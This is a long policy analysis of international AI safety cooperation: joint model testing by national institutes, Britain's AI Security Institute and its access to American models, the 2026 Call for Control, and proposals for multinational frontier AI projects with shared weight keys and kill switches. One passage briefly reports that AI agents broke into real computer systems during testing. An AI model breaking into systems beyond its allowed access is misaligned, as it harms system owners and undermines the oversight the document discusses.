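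One finding was that agents struggled with sensitive information even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore and South Korea followed this up in 2026 by testing agents on 12 routine tasks, including employee onboarding and web browsing. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) covers five kinds of mistake, such as failing to recognise a password as sensitive or sending internal information to outsiders. The two countries' institutes pooled their scenarios, software and scoring rules, so each gained material the other had developed.

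The exercises have passed on methods, software and some expertise, but much less information about frontier models. The second exercise used models that anyone could download, yet Vij and colleagues did not say which model produced which results. The United States, the member whose companies build the best models, is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

### A joint report and a joint fund

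The International AI Safety Report shares knowledge that is already public. Governments asked for it at Britain's 2023 AI summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 independent experts wrote the 2026 edition. Its advisory panel included representatives nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

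The International AI Safety Report helps a small government learn what researchers know without employing specialists in every subject. It does not give its writers the right to test models or see company records. The British government commissioned it, and its secretariat is part of Britain's AI Security Institute, so even this widely supported report relies on one national body to keep running.

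The Alignment Project pays for new research. Britain's institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from public, private and charitable sources. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, and the project had awarded its first 60 grants to teams in eight countries. Public bodies in Canada and Australia support it, as do companies including Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Researchers can receive computing capacity as well as money.

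The Alignment Project resembles the IAEA support programmes in that several countries help pay for work that all of them can use. But the IAEA asks for a tool and has inspectors ready to use it, while the Project funds researchers and leaves others to adopt what they discover. Several of its backers also sell the systems that the research is supposed to make safer, so they can apply good results quickly, but they may be less enthusiastic about research suggesting that a profitable system should not exist.

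### Why institutes hold back

Institutes are cautious about publishing tests that contain dangerous knowledge. To check whether a model can help make a biological weapon, an evaluator needs difficult questions and correct answers, which might also help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would explain what they tested and how, but withhold sensitive data and ways around safeguards. Withholding the questions also keeps them out of models' training data, where they would inflate later scores. But other institutes then have to trust a result they can't fully reproduce.

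Company contracts can hinder the sharing of knowledge even when the knowledge itself is harmless. The developer of a closed model decides who may test it before release and can require testers to keep the results confidential. The developer may accept one government's testers because they will help find faults, but see little benefit in telling nine other governments about those faults.

Governments also classify findings that affect national security. Anthropic says that American officials gave even it only verbal evidence for the June 2026 order. If so, they are unlikely to give written findings to a foreign institute. An ally could receive a warning that a model is dangerous without the details it needs to judge whether the warning is right.

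Members also differ in how much work they can do. Two models answering 699 prompts in ten languages produce almost 14,000 answers to mark, and the agent tasks required judges to read whole sequences of actions. Australia drew on five outside research groups for the language tests, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Smaller institutes can still contribute what larger ones lack. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent tests, and its staff could judge answers in Kiswahili. But an institute also needs computing capacity to test a frontier model at length. France's institute recommends starting with small tests and doing more only if the results could change a decision, which saves money but may miss rare failures.

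Some safety methods can also make models more capable. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers use "capability elicitation", finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out its best performance. NAAIMES warns that a test without it may seriously underestimate what a model can do. The same techniques can help customers get more work out of the model or criminals get more help from it. Training models with human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow people's intentions, also made chatbots much more useful commercially.

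Institutes don't need to keep all such methods secret. Leading developers already know many of them, and a weak test can give false reassurance. The case for secrecy is stronger when a method works on only a few advanced systems and would help a rival catch up.

### What a standing body would need

An international body that tested models itself would need more than the present network has. Its staff would need a legal right to examine models before release, or at least before wide use. They would also need secure computers to run the models on, because a company is unlikely to send its weights anywhere less secure. The body would need its own confidential tests, permanent staff who could keep secrets from their home governments, and money that did not depend on any one company's goodwill.

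| Need | IAEA | Network of AI institutes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to inspect | Safeguards agreements with states | No comparable treaty; access depends on companies and governments |
| Tools | Its own equipment, much of it developed with members' help | Members' software, including Inspect and Moonshot |
| People | Its own inspectors, many trained at national laboratories | Staff of the national institutes |
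| Money | A regular budget plus voluntary contributions | National budgets |
| Results | The agency reaches its own conclusions | Members publish joint reports but keep much of their own testing separate |

The IAEA depends on national laboratories for its tools but carries out its own inspections, under agreements with governments. In 2015 it applied such agreements in 181 states and carried out 2,114 inspections. An inspector may measure uranium with an American instrument, but enters the plant under the agency's authority. An AI body with excellent software but no right of access would have the tools to inspect without the authority to do so.

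The two bodies would also depend on their suppliers in different ways. Los Alamos has to update its courses for new reactors and fuels, but plutonium gives off the same radiation every year. AI tests go out of date much faster, because the best models may all score too highly for a test to distinguish between them, or may have learned the answers in training. A standing body would continually need new tests, and the people best able to design them would often work for the companies or governments it was checking.

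The international body would also have fewer alternatives if a supplier withdrew. The IAEA has 24 support programmes, though they don't all offer the same things, whereas few governments have tested frontier models in depth. Experts on loan could fill the gaps, as they do at the IAEA, but an expert paid by an AI developer could not credibly judge that developer's model. The body would therefore need to pay its core testers from its regular budget, as the IAEA pays its inspectors.

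An international body could begin with open-weight models, which it could test without anyone's permission. That would let its staff practise together and build a record that governments could check. For closed models, the body might send testers into a company's data centre and have them take away only the results, leaving the weights in place. Because the company would control the equipment, the testers would need some way to confirm that they were examining the same model that customers would receive.

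## Britain's bid to lead from safety expertise

No international body has a legal right to test frontier models, and Britain's experience is the best guide to how much a state can achieve without that right. Britain has had no domestically owned frontier developer since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Its governments have instead tried to lead by becoming expert at testing the models American companies build.

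### From taskforce to institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government created a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, gave it £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. That November Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union promised to study the risks of advanced AI together. Getting both the United States and China to sign was a diplomatic success for Britain, but the declaration put no limits on developers.

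The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa calls it the first state-backed body dedicated to evaluating the safety of advanced models. Seven other countries founded institutes over the next two years or so, though Rachovitsa considers only the British one well resourced.

The institute does less than the Sentinel laboratory Blair and Hague proposed, and is much cheaper, because it tests frontier models without trying to build them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has roughly 100 employees, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Blair and Hague's benchmark of £1 billion a year was therefore far too high for a body that only tests.

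In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit, a successor to the Bletchley summit. The government then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa overstates the change when she argues that the institute now studies only security risks, such as attacks by malicious people, and neglects accidents and wider harm to society. The institute has since launched the Alignment Project and published a large study of how chatbots persuade people. Her criticism is fairer about bias and discrimination, because the then technology secretary questioned whether staff should study them at all. The new emphasis suited the US government, which dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June.

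### What the access rests on

The institute tests models with their developers' permission, and no British law obliges a company to hand one over. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". It had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It has long-standing arrangements with the main companies and agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind (2025). Such a memorandum normally records the two sides' intentions without giving either legally enforceable rights.

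Companies agree anyway, partly because the testers help them find and fix faults. A company can also tell customers that a government has examined its model.

By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Very few outsiders could have done this work. No company would let a competitor examine its unreleased models, so only a body that all the companies trust can run the same tests on several companies' models before release.

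Some of the AI Security Institute's other findings depend less on special access. It compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models, and found that two recent Chinese open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Anyone with the right skills could have made this comparison once the models were publicly available. The result still matters for leverage, because a state that loses access to the newest closed model may be able to download something similar within about half a year.

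Outsiders can't tell how complete the institute's access is. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. But in January, when asked in a parliamentary question whether four other developers had matched the access that Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 3, Narayan declined to say, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government can therefore publicise the institute's tests without disclosing which models it was unable to test.

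### The Call and the speeches at the UN

By September 2026 several developers had admitted that their AI agents had broken into real computer systems during testing. On 21 September a group of governments led by Norway and Finland responded with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the Finnish president. The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
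2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. Members of the United Nations should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

Leaders and foreign ministers of 20 countries signed the Call, as did the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Some press reports gave higher numbers or included France, but the Finnish list does not include France, Britain, the United States or China. The Call is not binding and remains open to other countries.

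The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI and would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. A few hours later, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the assembly that Britain would be an "honest broker". He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" to ensure that AI development is safe and that governments have the transparency and access they need to prepare. Hughes, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, reports that Burnham based Britain's claim to this role on its good relations with all sides, since it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the European Union, and works with China, India and Brazil.

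Burnham's chosen forum is the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Its leaders will meet in Manchester, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). The United States and China both belong, so an agreement there would cover the countries that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any text. As a broker, Britain could find terms that both countries might accept, but its expertise in testing models doesn't give it a way to make either of them want an agreement.

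### Why Britain did not sign

Burnham said the G20 plan would bring together other countries' initiatives, including Norway's, but he didn't sign the Call. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, offered another explanation. Hughes reports that Jones saw Britain's special access to American models through the institute as one reason for the government to stay close to Washington. This is a former colleague's interpretation, not an official statement. If he is right, the access that was supposed to give Britain influence has also made it more cautious about using that influence.

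Jones thought that Britain could sign anyway and offer to negotiate with the United States about how to apply the Call. Later events give this view some support. On 15 November Britain signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and three of the nine other signatories, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, had also signed the Call. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) adds that Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The United States was evidently still willing to work with the Call's supporters, but they had less to lose than Britain because none of their governments had received Mythos early.

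Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls Britain "noticeably absent" from the Call but argues that it could still have a role in coordinating middle powers. That would differ from brokering between Washington and Beijing, because a government that organises the middle powers has to be willing to join them in positions the United States dislikes, even if this makes it less useful as a go-between.

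### Three weeks without the newest models

Britain's caution did not protect its access to new models. In September Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's latest restricted model. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a second case within a month in which Anthropic did not submit a model. The institute had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

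On 24 September, two days after Burnham's speech, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that a senior American official said the White House wanted to secure the country's own systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". The institute's early access to Mythos, Fable and Astra is hard to reconcile with that statement, unless American officials had already finished testing those models.

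Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Burnham spoke, so the restriction was probably not a punishment for the speech. Like the June order against Fable 5, it shows that the American government can decide which foreigners get access to an American company's model. Britain therefore needs consent from both the developer and Washington, and it has no binding agreement on access with either. The 1958 nuclear agreement, by contrast, put the exchange of secrets into a treaty.

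The restriction didn't last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, although The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither the White House nor the companies had responded to questions about it. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports him saying that the government had worked for weeks to keep its access, in talks with American officials and developers in New York and at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland.

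LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credits the reversal to Narayan's lobbying. That is plausible, and it suggests that the Americans value British testing. But the White House had only asked for a delay until its own review, so some access might have returned without lobbying. Narayan's example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it involved Google, which was not one of the two companies in Politico's report.

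### Norway and the G20

On 12 November Narayan signed a statement with Norway's digitalisation minister, seven weeks after Britain stayed out of the Norwegian-led Call. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists areas where the two governments will explore working together. The institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share methods for testing models and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The countries might also host each other's public computing work, try out each other's chips and develop AI for defence. They will also look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives on international rules could reinforce each other.

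Norway can offer clean energy and secure sites, and Britain can offer experienced testers. But the statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on available funding. It doesn't commit either country to limits on AI or to a common position at the G20. It may help Burnham's plan mainly by repairing relations with the government behind the Call before Britain takes the chair.

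The British Parliament has also begun some preparation. On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* with a call for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027. A convention would go further than Burnham's principles and standards, because countries that ratified it would normally take on legal duties.

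### Turning access into law

Britain could rely less on goodwill if it made access a legal requirement. Officials have already threatened companies with legislation if they don't give full visibility of new models. The government's plans are more modest. In October Narayan said the government would amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to help organisations cope with attacks by AI and loss of control over it. The changes would include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

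In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Polo also pointed out that the duty to report might fall only on operators of essential services, such as hospitals or power companies, which would be the victims of an incident. Four days before the speech, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

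The Commons committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards and wants much stronger law. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, with a new regulator separate from the institute.

| Issue | Position in November 2026 | What the committee recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies decide whether to allow it | Legal powers to obtain access |
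| Serious incidents | Ministers are considering reporting rules | Mandatory reports, including near misses |
| Unsafe systems | No general power to stop a developer | A regulator that could pause training, block a release or suspend a service |
| International rules | Burnham seeks common principles through the G20 | A convention on AI safety |

Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes a division of work in which ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This would let the institute's staff keep working with companies as technical partners while another body gives the orders.

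A British law would still have limits. The committee concedes that most advanced models come from companies outside Britain's legal reach. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might prefer to delay its British release, leaving customers there without the model. If the American government told an American company to withhold a model that British law required it to share, the company would almost certainly obey its own government. The testing condition would be more effective if the countries that signed the Call adopted it too, since a developer would find it much harder to give up all their markets at once.

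### How much influence expertise has bought

Britain's expertise has given it influence with governments and companies, early access to many models, and a large part in the network of AI institutes, which uses British testing software. Its spending on this expertise has achieved more than a similar sum would have achieved in building models. The expertise may also have helped to attract investment. In October the government announced a biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and another £120 million for Britain's institute, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The companies had other reasons to pay, including an interest in preventing a pandemic, so the institute deserves at most part of the credit.

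Britain has not obtained a binding promise from any developer or from either of the two leading states. The Trump administration, which has dismissed much of the concern about AI safety, has done better with the companies. Its AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord agreed to hire outside auditors of model safety by the end of the month. They also set a date in January for minimum standards of internal control. These promises are not law, but they have deadlines, and the companies made them to a government that can shut their models down.

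The institute is also easier to replace than its reputation suggests. In November OpenAI gave four private evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal systems, including source code, training data and unfinished models. OpenAI linked the arrangement to its commitments under the American accord, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that can choose its examiners has less reason to accept conditions from a British one. The institute still has an advantage in tests that require secret intelligence, which private evaluators usually can't see.

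British ministers act as if the country needs more than expertise. In June the government said its investment in the country's own AI capabilities was £1.6 billion, most of it for hardware. UK Sovereign AI's *24 months*, an essay by a minister, argues that Britain needs successful AI companies "who answer to Britain". The minister compares AI with social media, where the government has to negotiate with foreign firms whose lawmakers are overseas.

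### The case for verification

A cheaper suggestion is to add a second speciality. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that Britain should develop tools for proving what a data centre is doing, so that states can check that everyone is keeping to an agreement. The author runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that works on such tools, and discloses this commercial interest.

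A verification system might have to show that chips are only answering users' questions and not training a forbidden model. Researchers have proposed recording a sample of the work and repeating it on a separate machine that both sides trust. If the results match, the chips did what their owner declared, at least for that sample. An owner could cheat by disguising training as ordinary use, so tomsmilton wants the institute to attack a pilot system that Amodo is building and see whether institute staff can do this undetected. Similar tools could confirm that customers receive the same model that testers examined.

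A £10 million project would put Britain in front in verification for international AI agreements, because the field is still small. tomsmilton estimates that the whole world has spent less than £15 million on it and has about 15 engineers working on it full time. There is also some demand, since more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Britain has relevant experience too. In 1988 and 1990 it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to test whether a state could prove compliance without revealing secrets. tomsmilton suggests doing the same in British data centres.

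Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that the government expects verification to be important to reducing serious AI risks. Narayan has said that Britain could in future build on the institute's skills and the country's history of chip design.

Verification suits an honest broker better than testing does, because it would help two rivals who don't trust each other, and Britain could start work on it without access to anyone's best model. A government that already wants an agreement may refuse to sign because it can't check the other side's compliance, and good verification tools would remove that obstacle. But they wouldn't give the United States or China a reason to accept limits in the first place, and they wouldn't address Trump's objection, which is to international control itself.

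Britain would also have trouble keeping any lead it gained. tomsmilton wants the National Cyber Security Centre to help attack and strengthen the tools, but the centre belongs to GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. China would therefore have good reason to suspect a hidden weakness in them, much as Pakistan did with American locks for its nuclear weapons. The best answer is to publish the designs so that every government can inspect them and build its own copies. Britain could then contribute the people who understand the tools best, but it couldn't threaten to withhold the tools.

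## Designs for an international project

A state that offers testers or verification tools to a joint project, as Britain might, gets a say only if the project's rules give it one. Published designs differ on who founds the project, what the founders contribute, who votes, who holds the models' weights and who may build advanced AI outside it. They also differ in what they assume a state has at home, from a complete frontier AI industry to enough money to buy shares.

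### A coalition with an American majority

Forethought proposes nine founding countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea are important to chip production. Taiwan has the leading chip factories but would not be a founder, because Forethought thinks leaving it out would make China more likely to take part. Taiwan and China could still buy shares and become ordinary members.

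The allies would form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, which would strengthen their position. They would contribute money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. One or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would develop the models under contract.

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, half split equally and half by population. Investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get a share of the profits without any votes.

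Votes follow ownership, so the United States could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include which company builds the models, what constraints the models' values must meet, and when to release a model. The note also describes a second requirement, the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the attached draft treaty omits it. Without it, the United States could take every decision alone if companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, because it would then have about 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds.

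Starting or pausing a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the American majority could decide it, within a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. This is a weakness because the main safety benefit Forethought expects is the chance to slow down. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, get well ahead of every rival, and use that lead to pause at dangerous points. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. An ally that doubted the American government's willingness to pause would be helping to speed up work it could not stop by voting.

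Members would need the project's approval to train models above its computing threshold, along with checks that the models could not do much to automate AI research. Non-members that stopped frontier training would get cheap, restricted access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that continued frontier training would lose all AI trade with members.

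### Who could unlock or stop the models

Forethought proposes encrypting each model's weights and giving every founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. These measures are meant to prevent the United States from taking over the project once the project has built AGI.

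Splitting the weights would protect stored copies. But a data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that seized a working data centre might obtain a usable copy. The project would have to rely on the switches in that case, and the note doesn't specify whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, a founder such as New Zealand could halt the whole project during an unrelated dispute.

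*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a more precise mechanism for a different kind of project. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. Two-thirds of the countries could stop the machines together, but no country could do so alone. Partners would still need to inspect the hardware regularly, because a host that controls the building has time to remove the mechanism.

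### Private, national or joint development

Compared with a project run by the United Nations, Forethought's coalition would be easier to set up, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and would be less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. But it would be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. Compared with a purely American project, it might have a longer lead over competitors because members would pool resources. A longer lead would leave more time for pauses and reduce the pressure to develop dangerous military systems.

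The author is least sure how an international project compares with well-regulated private companies. The concerns are bureaucracy, how unusual the arrangement would be, and how much power a project with a monopoly would hold.

The author replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to abuse that power than one country. Each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks. One elected leader might want to rule as a dictator, but it is much less likely that most would. This is a good argument for a coalition whose members can block one another. It is weaker when one member has 52% of the votes, because that member's leader can outvote the rest and the views of the typical leader matter little.

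Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, made a similar comparison in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He ranked private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project came first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and preventing misuse. It came second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. Private development came first only for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus on them.

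### An American partnership and the allies' threat

Belfield's allied project would give partners less formal power than Forethought's would. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads while allies share the cost and do some of the work. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

The partnership would begin with one pilot model and pay for a larger computing cluster each time the previous stage succeeded. All the clusters would be in the United States, with American security staff. Users in partner countries could reach a model over the internet, or licensed organisations there could receive the weights and run them under monitoring. Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that supplies fuel to power stations in several countries.

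He would have chipmakers sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, leaving other developers with the previous generation. He would not ban private frontier training, but the chip restriction would achieve much of the same result.

Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after informing or consulting the others. This fits badly with his claim that the project would be safer because it included several decision-makers. Allies could object and, as a last resort, leave, but leaving would damage the project most before they had paid. Once their money had gone into data centres on American soil, they would be in much the same position as Britain in 1946.

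Belfield thinks the allies' resources would also give them leverage before they joined. If the United States insisted on going alone, they could withhold what it needed and put it into a project of their own, which would combine Dutch and East Asian chip production, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls this very much a second-best option. He doubts that East Asian allies could defend themselves if the United States withdrew its protection, or that Britain or France would protect them instead.

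Stopping shipments of finished chips from Taiwan would hurt an American project fastest, but Taiwan is among the places that most need American protection. The Netherlands could stop exporting lithography machines at less risk to itself, although the shortage would develop slowly because chip factories would keep using the machines they already had. Withholding researchers or energy would be a weaker threat.

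The allies would also struggle to use what they withheld. Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's chips to Nvidia's designs, so the allies could not simply keep the chips and would need competitive designs and software of their own. Belfield suggests that a European research programme, reportedly worth €100 billion over five to seven years, could be the core of their project. That sum is less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks a frontier laboratory would cost over four years. Any delay to the American project would also help China, which many of the allies have their own reasons to fear.

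Like the threat to switch suppliers, this one might win the allies guaranteed access or a right to consultation, but probably not a veto over American models.

### Building without either superpower

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that "bridge powers", their name for middle powers with substantial AI skills, develop frontier models together without the United States or China. The 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio and several researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argue that countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems or become weaker by avoiding them. They don't think open-weight models are a lasting alternative, because security agencies will probably press developers to stop releasing them once they become dangerous enough.

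Their cost projections, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

A group of rich countries could clearly afford one cluster and one training run. But the table leaves out staff costs, and a leading laboratory may carry out several such projects a year, according to the paper. The projections are also unreliable, according to the paper. The head of Anthropic had expected individual training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times the paper's figure.

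Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. That average would pay for about 25 of the training clusters projected for that year. Much of the money goes to buildings and to computers that serve customers, so it doesn't prove that a training cluster costs more than projected. But those customers also provide revenue for the next model, and a new public laboratory would not have that revenue.

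Abecassis and colleagues don't expect bridge powers to match American spending soon. In October 2025, on the data they use, the other six members of the G7 had computing capacity equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. They believe better methods could make up some of the difference, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They also think bridge powers could compete on reliability, because hospitals, banks and governments need systems they can trust more than they need the highest benchmark scores. Both points support building a good model, but they are weaker evidence that a partnership could keep up with the frontier, which Abecassis and colleagues say would probably need significantly more investment.

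Like the post on the OECD's site, the plan relied on having five European gigafactories by 2027. Europe opened the tender so late that even if construction took only two years, they would not be finished before summer 2028. The sites would have half a million chips in total, a sixth of the number in Leicht's plan. The closest real project, the European Future AI Initiative, has initial five-year commitments totaling less than the projected cost of one leading training run this year.

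The plan also depends on the United States, the country from which it is meant to make its members independent. According to its notes, sufficient computing power in practice "means U.S.-produced GPUs", the processors that train most AI models, and the plan assumes continued access to them. After the order against Fable 5, a careful government would want to know what the partnership would do if that access stopped.

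Abecassis and colleagues leave most of the rules to the founding members. They suggest a few central research sites, contributions in money or in kind, and appointed managers who can act quickly. Members would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, which are very different choices for safety. The plan also does not limit what others may build, so its effect on safety would depend on the laboratory's conduct and on whether competitors copied it.

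### A European CERN, an Airbus and a monopoly

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes more detailed rules. Membership would start with countries in the European Economic Area plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each would appoint one political representative to a board. A country's vote would depend partly on how much it invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Full members could use the most secure models, while partial members would be limited to less sensitive work. The board could suspend or expel a country that shared technology without permission.

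Under the proposal, members would also agree in advance to change the institution's own rules when AI reaches certain capabilities, by adding oversight, tightening security or vetting staff. This is a real safety measure because members would make those choices before they were under pressure to release a valuable model. But it would apply only inside the institution, so outside companies and governments could still build whatever they liked.

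Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, thought that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would probably take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on at most five sites. No such institution exists yet, and the new European laboratory is studying a far smaller computing plan.

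The EU could set up the legal body fairly quickly. EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing organisation, was operating ten months after it was proposed, but it then had difficulty hiring specialists and had only 36 staff in 2023. A frontier laboratory would need much rarer people and would have to compete for them with companies that can pay far more.

Supporters of an "Airbus for AI" point to another European success, a company that grew out of cooperation among several countries' aircraft industries and sells to airlines around the world. A comparable AI company would have to earn money from customers, which would test whether its models were any good but might also lead it to release them early. Forethought's "Airbus for AGI" is a different idea, since allies would mainly use it as a threat.

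A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further. Their Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have been the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would have enforced a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still have made narrower systems. The proposal left open how governments would agree on the moratorium or enforce it. Forethought's plan also aims for a monopoly, but it offers countries trade and a share of the profits for complying.

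### Alternatives to a joint laboratory

Bostrom questions whether governments need to found a new organization. Under his proposal, one or more private companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide would buy shares in them. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and the shares with the most votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. A single country might be able to hold up to about 20%.

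The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Data centres abroad, treaties and influential foreign shareholders would make that promise harder to break. The arrangement could begin at once, because it relies on existing property law and stock markets. Investors would not need an AI industry of their own.

Bostrom also argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude almost 96% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, on which 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. He puts global share ownership at about 0.90–0.92 and an American project at 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. Both are extremely unequal, and the figures measure ownership better than control, because fund managers usually vote on behalf of the people whose money they invest.

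For a foreign government, the greater problem is that shares don't guarantee access. A British pension fund with a stake in Anthropic would still have lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Bostrom accepts that the host might restrict exports and that rivals such as China would probably continue their own programmes. He claims only that shared profits might make those programmes somewhat less urgent. However, his proposal needs much less political agreement than the others.

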